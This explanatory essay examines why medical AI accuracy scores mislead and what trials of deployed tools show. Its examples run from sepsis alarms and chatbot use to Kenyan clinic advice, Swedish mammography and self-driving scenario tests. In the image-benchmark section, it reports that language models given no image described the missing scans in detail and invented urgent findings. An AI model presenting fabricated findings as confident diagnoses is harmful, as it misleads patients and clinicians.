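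Models are especially vulnerable to distribution shift if they have learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the illness. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

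In the training data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861. Networks could easily learn this ranking, because one that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from each. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital was no help, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

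Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or about ten times as common at one. The imbalance raised the network's score on new X-rays from the same hospitals, but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the network had used the hospital as a clue. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks trained at just one of the hospitals did about as well in Indiana as at that hospital.

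DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found similar shortcuts during the pandemic. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* showed that networks relied on features such as lettering on the X-ray and did worse at new hospitals. Such shortcuts are hard to notice with an ordinary test set because they work there too. External validation, or testing at places whose data was not used to build the model, is more likely to expose them, unless the new hospital shares the pattern.

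### Proxy targets

A model can be accurate and still predict the wrong thing. Developers often cannot measure what they care about, so they train the model on a proxy that is easier to measure. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Testing how well the software predicted costs would not have revealed this.

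The sepsis alarm's target is also a proxy, since patients count as septic only if staff order cultures and antibiotics. If the alarm prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the patient may meet the definition, and the alarm would be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model came into use. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff.

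They also compared three official definitions of sepsis on the same 198,494 hospital visits. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. An AUC is therefore hard to compare with others unless its definition of sepsis is given.

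### Patient groups within the average

At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and almost none of them had sepsis. Most were probably easy to tell apart from septic patients, which raises the overall AUC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Doctors most need help with these patients, so the overall score exaggerates how much the model helps.

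Age made a similar difference in the Boston study:

| Age | Share of stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 0.87 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 0.86 |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 0.75 |

Patients over 69 accounted for 24% of hospital stays but, on these figures, about 61% of patients with false alarms. Among patients under 34, the alarm was rarely wrong when it did not go off, but it missed about two-thirds of the few who had sepsis.

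Neither Tuttle and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues found large differences between racial groups beyond those associated with how common sepsis was. However, both audits used the recorded definition of sepsis. If doctors were slower to order cultures for one group, some of that group's missed cases would not appear in the data.

A group can also be too rare to noticeably affect an average. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) compared how models such as GPT-5 interpret medical images of typical and unusual anatomy. The models did worse on the unusual images, and none of nine other phrasings of the instructions closed the gap. A test set drawn from ordinary patients would contain very few such images.

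### Medical exam scores of language models

Language models now do very well on medical exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical examination. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), the best models tested in September 2026 scored 94.7% on questions from the US licensing exam, compared with 87% for human experts. Since 2025, researchers have been trying to find out how much of this performance depends on the form of the test.

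The simplest change is to hide the answer options. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this, the average score of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Random guessing explains little of the fall. A model that could answer 76.4% of four-option questions without guessing, and picked at random on the rest, would score 82.3%, so removing the guesses should lower its score by only about six points. Models presumably also use the options to rule out wrong answers or as cues to the right one. But some exam questions ask for the best of the listed treatments, and these are harder for anyone to answer without the list. Patients don't come with a list of possible answers, so the lower score is probably more relevant to a doctor who wants a diagnosis.

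Models may also have seen the questions during training, since many are on the internet. To test this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, and all of them scored higher on the questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. Yet for every model, the questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct formed the largest group. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no difference between published questions and newly written ones. Memorisation therefore seems to raise the scores somewhat but not to explain most of them.

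Tests with images have proved much less reliable. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from questions based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and GPT-5's score fell only from 80.9% to 67.6%. A good doctor could guess some diagnoses from the written history, so they picked out 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right without the images, compared with the 20% expected by chance. When they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score without images dropped to 20%, so it had apparently been using the wrong options as clues.

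GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same questions without images, because it often refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing scan, but it counts as an error in the accuracy score.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six image benchmarks when they received no images. The models often described the missing images in detail, and some of the findings they invented would have required urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore still receive a confident diagnosis.

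Asadi and colleagues also took a small model that cannot process images and trained it on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they tested and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Like the network that recognised hospitals, it had learned patterns in the data that were unrelated to lungs. A high score on this benchmark therefore does not show that a model can read X-rays.

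These results are stronger evidence of flaws in the benchmarks than in the models. A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. On the 175 questions that required an image, GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 66.3% when it received the images, and to 90.9% when the wrong options were also irrelevant. However, some specialised models appear to ignore the image. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested SlideChat, which answers questions about tissue slides, and found no detectable loss of accuracy when the model received no slide or the wrong one.

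Rewording questions can change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* found that paraphrasing had no measurable effect on the accuracy of four systems but changed between 8% and 23% of their answers. Suppose a medical model answers 100 questions, each about a different patient, and gets 80 right. If rewording the questions makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the model still scores 80%, but 20 patients get a different answer.

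Some benchmark questions are flawed. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from four widely used benchmarks and found many questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information. One asked only for the "concentration of tropicamide", an eye drug that comes in more than one strength. The last few points on such a benchmark may reflect how well a model guesses what the question writer meant.

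Exams also tend to supply all the relevant facts, but a doctor has to collect them. Rao and colleagues took 21 models through clinical cases step by step in a 2026 test, Technology Networks reports. All of the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with the full information, but they did poorly at earlier stages, such as listing possible diagnoses to investigate.

### What accuracy scores are good for

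Accuracy scores are most reliable for comparing two systems on the same cases, because many of the distortions affect both. Wong and colleagues could show that Epic's second model was better than its first because both had scored the same patients. Low scores are also informative, since an alarm that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases in ordinary use has a serious problem whichever definition of sepsis is best.

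Exam scores for language models are still some evidence of progress. Gu and colleagues found that newer models also did modestly better on the harder versions of their tests. A model that fails a licensing exam is unlikely to be a good medical adviser, though passing is not enough to make it one.

A hospital can use local scores to choose a threshold and estimate the work it would create before anyone has to respond to an alarm. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess 8.7 patients for each case found, or about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals over the study period. The hospitals could also track the score from week to week, and Dutta and colleagues saw no decline over nearly six months. A trial with patients is needed to find out whether 250 extra assessments a day would save lives, because that depends on what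 staff do with them.

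## Whether accurate medical AI improves care

A correct sepsis alert helps a patient only if staff see it, believe it and are free to act on it, and if the earlier treatment improves the outcome.

### From a correct output to a healthier patient

Suppose 100 patients in a hospital develop sepsis and the alarm catches 60 of them. Staff already suspect sepsis in half of the 60, so the alarm adds something new for 30 patients. Staff notice and believe it for 20 of these and manage to start treatment earlier for 15. Earlier treatment saves one of the 15, so

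lives saved = 100 × 60% × 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/15 = 1.

With these invented figures, a model that caught 72 patients instead of 60 would save 1.2 lives. The old model would save 1.5 if staff responded to all 30 useful alarms. A hospital would also have to subtract any harm caused by false alarms, such as unnecessary antibiotics or time taken from other patients.

Staff may ignore an alarm after too many false ones, but they can also trust it too much. A doctor may treat a patient who has no infection because the alarm sounded, or stop worrying about a septic patient because it stayed silent. When only one alarm in 12 is correct, doctors have good reason to examine the patient but little reason to prescribe treatment based on the alarm alone.

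To measure the whole path, researchers compare patients whose clinicians had the software with patients whose clinicians did not. The simplest way is to compare outcomes before and after a hospital installs it. Boussina and colleagues did this in San Diego and found that deaths among sepsis patients were 1.9 percentage points lower with the alarm. This is encouraging, but other changes at the hospital could have contributed. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the software at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

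### Eye screening in Thailand

Google ran one of the first studies of how a deep learning system fits into patient care. The software looked for retinal damage from diabetes, which can cause blindness. The study took place in Thailand, which had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be checked, and a result could take ten weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the software identified the damage with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

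Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the software. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses often worked in bad light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The software also had to upload each image, so staff at one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

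An accuracy score calculated only on accepted images leaves out patients whose images the system rejects. If a system is right about 95% of the images it accepts but rejects 20%, only 76% of patients get a correct result from it.

Google's team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images together with the patient's records, which avoided some unnecessary journeys (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). When the software worked, nurses could identify patients with the disease on the spot and refer them sooner.

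The AI remained accurate when used in Thai clinics. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients screened by the national programme up to March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The programme referred 31.5% of the patients, some because of unusable images or poor eyesight. Neither study shows whether fewer people went blind.

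### People who ask a chatbot

When patients consult a chatbot at home, no nurse or doctor checks what they type or how they understand the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider.

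Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario, chose a response and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

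| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with chatbots, which implies that the control group's success rate was at most about 48%.

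The second row of the table is on average about 26 percentage points lower than the first, largely because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added more later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress, and so received narrow answers.

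At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 39% were relevant, so they chose barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Two users seem to have judged the advice by how it sounded, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

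The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Poor communication explains less of the error in choosing a response, which matters more for safety. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants across all groups did so in 43%. Even if people had passed on every detail and followed every recommendation, they would still have chosen wrongly in more than 40% of cases.

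Two tests without human participants failed to predict these results. The models usually passed a set of medical exam questions about the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and had difficulty with different scenarios.

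The participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 each. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing information, but their higher exam scores are not evidence of this.

### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language model on real patients. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and displays the result as a traffic light. Green means no concern, yellow offers advice the officer can choose to open, and red opens a window the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

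Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that much of the work went into timing the check. Officers had to press a button to use the first version, and did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. The final version runs automatically whenever the officer finishes a section of the notes. Penda also relaxed the threshold for red alerts because early tests produced so many about missing details of the patient's history.

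Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. When Penda later phoned the patients, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

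The doctors had only the clinicians' notes to judge, and the tool prompts clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. Several of the study's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reviewed visits from the study in place of the doctors, which is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to grade another's work.

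*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. It randomised officers instead of patients because officers who used the tool for some patients would carry what they learned over to the others. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family doctors judged each possible failure without knowing which group the patient was in.

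| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Patients admitted to hospital or dead | 14 | 17 |
| Feverish patients given antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw comparison partly reflects where patients were treated.

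In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains quite possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two rates that average p, a trial needs roughly

16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,400 patients per group. They planned for 9,000 in total, since patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes and some patients drop out. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 11,000 per group even without these complications. For a fall in hospital admissions and deaths from 0.4% to 0.3%, the figure is about 56,000 per group. Simulations for the trial likewise pointed to more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided against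 extending it.

Halving the failure rate was an ambitious goal, because the tool can lower it only when an officer would otherwise have made a mistake that harmed the patient within two weeks, and the officer takes the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 284 cases. The advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases, so following every alert would sometimes have been wrong, but far less often than ignoring every alert. The panel's review covered only red alerts, so it doesn't show how often a green tick reassured an officer who had missed something.

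The officers with AI Consult again wrote better notes, and the panel more often judged their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient, while the model cost four cents, excluding installation and maintenance. That makes the tool worth considering even without a proven effect on health.

A 14-day outcome can also miss an important benefit. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes an officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Without the tool, the child might have seemed well for the next two weeks and been counted as a success.

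### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening has produced stronger evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The software, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

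AI support reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%, from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026). *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the rates were 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

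Finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and women who learn of them go through unnecessary treatment. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which appear after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive. Counting them also helps show whether radiologists trust the software too much, because a radiologist who looks less carefully when the software gives a low score will miss cancers that show up later.

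Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
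| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if the rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher with it than without it. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support met this standard. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the 12% reduction as established, but the difference of 11 cancers could be due to chance.

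The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 at screening instead of 5.0 would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%. The increase would have been the same even if the extra cancers were harmless.

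The increase from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 amounts to about 74 extra cancers in the AI group. If all of these would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the group should have had about 74 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have caused symptoms later or never. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) regards them as a benefit, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more worrying than those confined to the milk ducts, but some small ones also grow very slowly. The next screening round would help to settle the matter, because it should find fewer cancers if the AI found them early.

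MASAI did not measure whether fewer women died, but the case for AI-supported reading doesn't depend entirely on that, since earlier research had already shown that mammography screening reduces deaths from breast cancer. If AI-supported reading misses no more dangerous cancers than double reading, women should keep that benefit while radiologists do much less reading. The Kenyan trial, by contrast, had to show that the advice changed what officers did and that the change helped.

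Another Swedish trial tests a new use of AI scores, choosing which women to offer an extra MRI scan. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how researchers offered the trial to women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly chose which of them had the scan. The main outcome, advanced breast cancer, is measured over 27 months, so the researchers first published the number of cancers found by MRI.

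### How many devices have had such trials

Few medical AI products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the study. Of those 34, twelve had posted results and twelve had a published paper. Three had a trial whose main measure was a patient outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy.

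The count depends on how Abulibdeh and colleagues searched. They used a program to collect trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages for cleared devices, then looked for papers that cited those numbers. They also searched a database of medical papers for each device's name together with words such as "mortality". These searches could miss trials, because a later trial probably won't appear on a summary page written before the device was cleared, and a paper may not mention the device's name where a search can find it.

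MASAI seems to be one of the trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues missed. It tested Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as FDA-approved. The trial is in the registry they used, and their introduction cites an early MASAI paper. But MASAI took place only in Sweden, and their table lists no trial that took place in a single country outside the United States. The table also classes four of the 34 supposedly prospective trials as retrospective.

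Other counts suggest that prospective studies are somewhat more common. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined the FDA's documents for 691 devices and found that 53 (7.7%) had at least some prospectively collected data and six had a randomised trial. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of devices had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% had no clinical testing at all. These studies did not require a trial to be registered, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 2.5% figure. The true number of devices with outcome trials is probably higher than three, but such trials are rare in every count.

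A stronger objection is that many devices do not need an outcome trial. Nobody tests each new thermometer to see whether it saves lives, because doctors already know what to do with a temperature. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, and some radiology software only sharpens an image or measures an organ that a technician used to measure by hand. If the software's measurements match the technician's and doctors use them the same way, a good accuracy study is enough.

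That reasoning fails when the software changes who gets treated or what staff do. A more sensitive detector can find milder cases, for which the usual treatment may do less good. An alarm creates work for staff, and a triage tool determines which scans get less attention. The sepsis alarm and Transpara are both software of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not record how much each device does on its own or how closely doctors supervise it, so nobody can tell from their data how many of the other 1,323 devices need an outcome trial. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out that the lack of trials does not show that those devices are unsafe or ineffective.

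Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after clearance, devices undergo an outcome trial with at least 2,000 patients. By the formula above, 1,000 patients in each group would be enough to detect a fall in deaths from about 12% to 8%. That might be enough for a sepsis alarm with a very large effect, but it would be far too few for an adviser like Penda's or for breast screening. A fixed minimum would therefore make manufacturers pay for many trials too small to show whether the device improves outcomes. It would make more sense to require outcome trials only for devices that change treatment, and to base each trial's size on the expected effect.

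### Rare harms, other clinics and later versions

Even a large trial is too small to rule out rare harms. In the Kenyan trial, reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to AI Consult among 4,693 patients. The rule for a run without failures then gives 95% confidence that the tool seriously harms fewer than one patient in about 1,560. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so at a rate just below that limit, the tool could still seriously harm a patient about every two days. Reviewers may also miss harms that the tool caused, because these are difficult to recognise when a patient gets worse after advice that looked reasonable.

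Results may not carry over to other clinics either. Penda had already raised its clinicians' adherence to treatment guidelines from about 40% to over 90% with simpler reminders and other measures before it used language models. AI Consult therefore had less room to improve care than it would have in an ordinary public clinic, but a public clinic might also lack the tests or drugs that the software recommends. MASAI compared AI support with two radiologists. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI would not save a second reading, and its effect on missed cancers could be different.

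The software has often changed by the time a trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions were almost equal on interval cancers, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The new version would therefore probably do at least as well in MASAI's arrangement, but this inference from accuracy assumes that radiologists would respond to the new scores as they did to the old ones.

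Penda's trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and much stronger models have since appeared. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because late advice is of little use. A stronger model might catch more mistakes, but officers did not fully use most of the good advice they received. Improving how they respond to advice may help patients more than replacing the model.

Clinicians' response to the tool may also change over years, which a three-month trial cannot measure. In the earlier Penda study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could instead erode clinicians' skills. Penda could test for this by occasionally switching the tool off and seeing how well experienced users manage without it.

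## Scenario tests, simulation and deliberate sampling of rare events

Engineers testing a self-driving taxi fleet on the road have to wait for dangerous situations to arise, just as researchers running a clinical trial have to wait for patients to come to harm. Engineers can avoid much of the wait by creating dangerous situations in a simulator or on a test track. But a car crashes more often in tests made up mostly of emergencies than in ordinary use, so they also need a way to correct for their choice of tests when they estimate its ordinary crash rate.

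### Turning a description into test cases

Engineers start with a description in words, such as "another car cuts in ahead of the taxi". Zhao and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on scenario tests, describe how engineers make this more exact by putting it into a form that a computer can read, then adding variables and a range for each, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres. Choosing one value for every variable gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run.

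University of Michigan researchers published a detailed example in October 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, reduce a cut-in to two numbers: the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds when the other car starts to move across. The other car then keeps a constant speed. If the tested car is faster by Δv and the gap is d, it has to brake at a rate of at least

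Δv² ÷ 2d

to avoid a collision, ignoring its reaction time. With a gap of 10 metres and a difference of 5 metres per second, that is 1.25 metres per second squared, which is gentle. If the difference is 10 metres per second, it is 5, which is hard braking.

The researchers used 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to find out which gaps and speeds occur and how hard drivers brake. They left out cases that need almost no braking and cases that need harder braking than any recorded driver managed. They chose 36 cases from the rest, sampling most densely among the riskiest, which require harder braking than about 99% of the recorded drivers used. The tested car drives each case three times and fails the whole cut-in test if it collides even once.

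These 36 cases can represent all cut-ins only if a car that passes one also passes similar ones. Liu and colleagues assume that such a car probably will, and that passing a harder case is evidence about a smaller range of similar cases. They chose enough cases for 95% confidence under this assumption. This is weaker evidence than 95% confidence from a random sample, because it depends on their assumed probability of failure near each passed case. Several of the driving programs that Li and colleagues tested passed a hard case and failed an easier one, so testers would have to check the assumption for each system.

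### Failures per scenario

To turn results for separate kinds of scenario into a failure rate, Zhao and colleagues weight each kind by the operational profile. The result is the probability of failure per scenario, the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from that profile. If Pᵢ is the share of scenarios that are of kind i, and θᵢ is the chance of failure in that kind, then

θ = Σ Pᵢ × θᵢ.

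Here is the calculation with invented figures for three kinds:

| Kind of scenario | Share of all scenarios | Failures when it occurs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9 per million |
| Another car cuts in | 9% | 1 in 10,000 | 9 per million |
| A pedestrian steps out | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 per million |
| All | 100% | 1 in 50,000 | 19.9 per million |

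A team that ran equal numbers of all three kinds and ignored their shares would calculate a failure rate of one in 2,700 scenarios, which is 18 times too high.

Errors in the estimated share of each scenario matter as much as errors in the tests. If pedestrians step out in 2% of scenarios rather than the assumed 1%, the true failure rate is about 50% higher than estimated, and no number of simulated tests would reveal the mistake.

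Splitting a rate in this way can save a lot of driving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten ways to reduce road testing and explains how to combine evidence from two sources. Suppose road data show with 97.5% confidence that difficult cut-ins occur no more than once per 1,000 miles. Simulation then shows with the same confidence that the car crashes in fewer than one in 10,000 of them, which takes about 36,900 runs without a crash. The two 2.5% chances of error add up to 5%, so the team can claim with 95% confidence that the car has less than one cut-in crash per 10 million miles. Showing this by driving alone would take 30 million miles without such a crash.

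The claim may be wrong if other drivers cut in front of the tested car more often than they did in front of the cars that supplied the road data. This may happen if the tested car is cautious and leaves a large gap ahead.

### Importance sampling

A simulator that copies ordinary traffic still needs many runs. As in the mileage calculations, estimating a crash rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 crashes, which means about 96 million runs if one run in a million has a crash. For a relative error of 1%, *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) gives 10 billion runs.

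Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous events more common in the test and then counting each crash as less than one. If a run x has probability P(x) in ordinary traffic and q(x) in the test, its weight is

w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x).

The estimated crash rate is the total weight of the runs that ended in a crash, divided by the number of all runs. In the ideal case, the test makes every kind of crash more common by the same factor, here 10,000:

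| | Ordinary traffic | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash per run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Runs needed for 96 crashes | 96 million | 9,600 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 1/10,000 |
| Total weight of the crashes | 96 | 0.0096 |
| Estimated crash rate | 1 per million | 1 per million |

In practice the weights are unequal, which reduces the saving. If one of the 96 crashes has 100 times the weight of each of the others, it accounts for just over half of the estimate. The margin of error is then about 100% instead of 20%, as if the testers had seen only four crashes.

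Weights become more unequal when the test changes many events in the same run, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at every step. If the test doubles the probability of each of ten manoeuvres that lead to a crash, the crash has a weight of 1/1,024. A crash that involves only one such manoeuvre has a weight of 1/2, which is 512 times as large. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the variance of the estimate grows roughly exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a run, although a well-designed sampler can reduce it.

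### Failures the sampler misses

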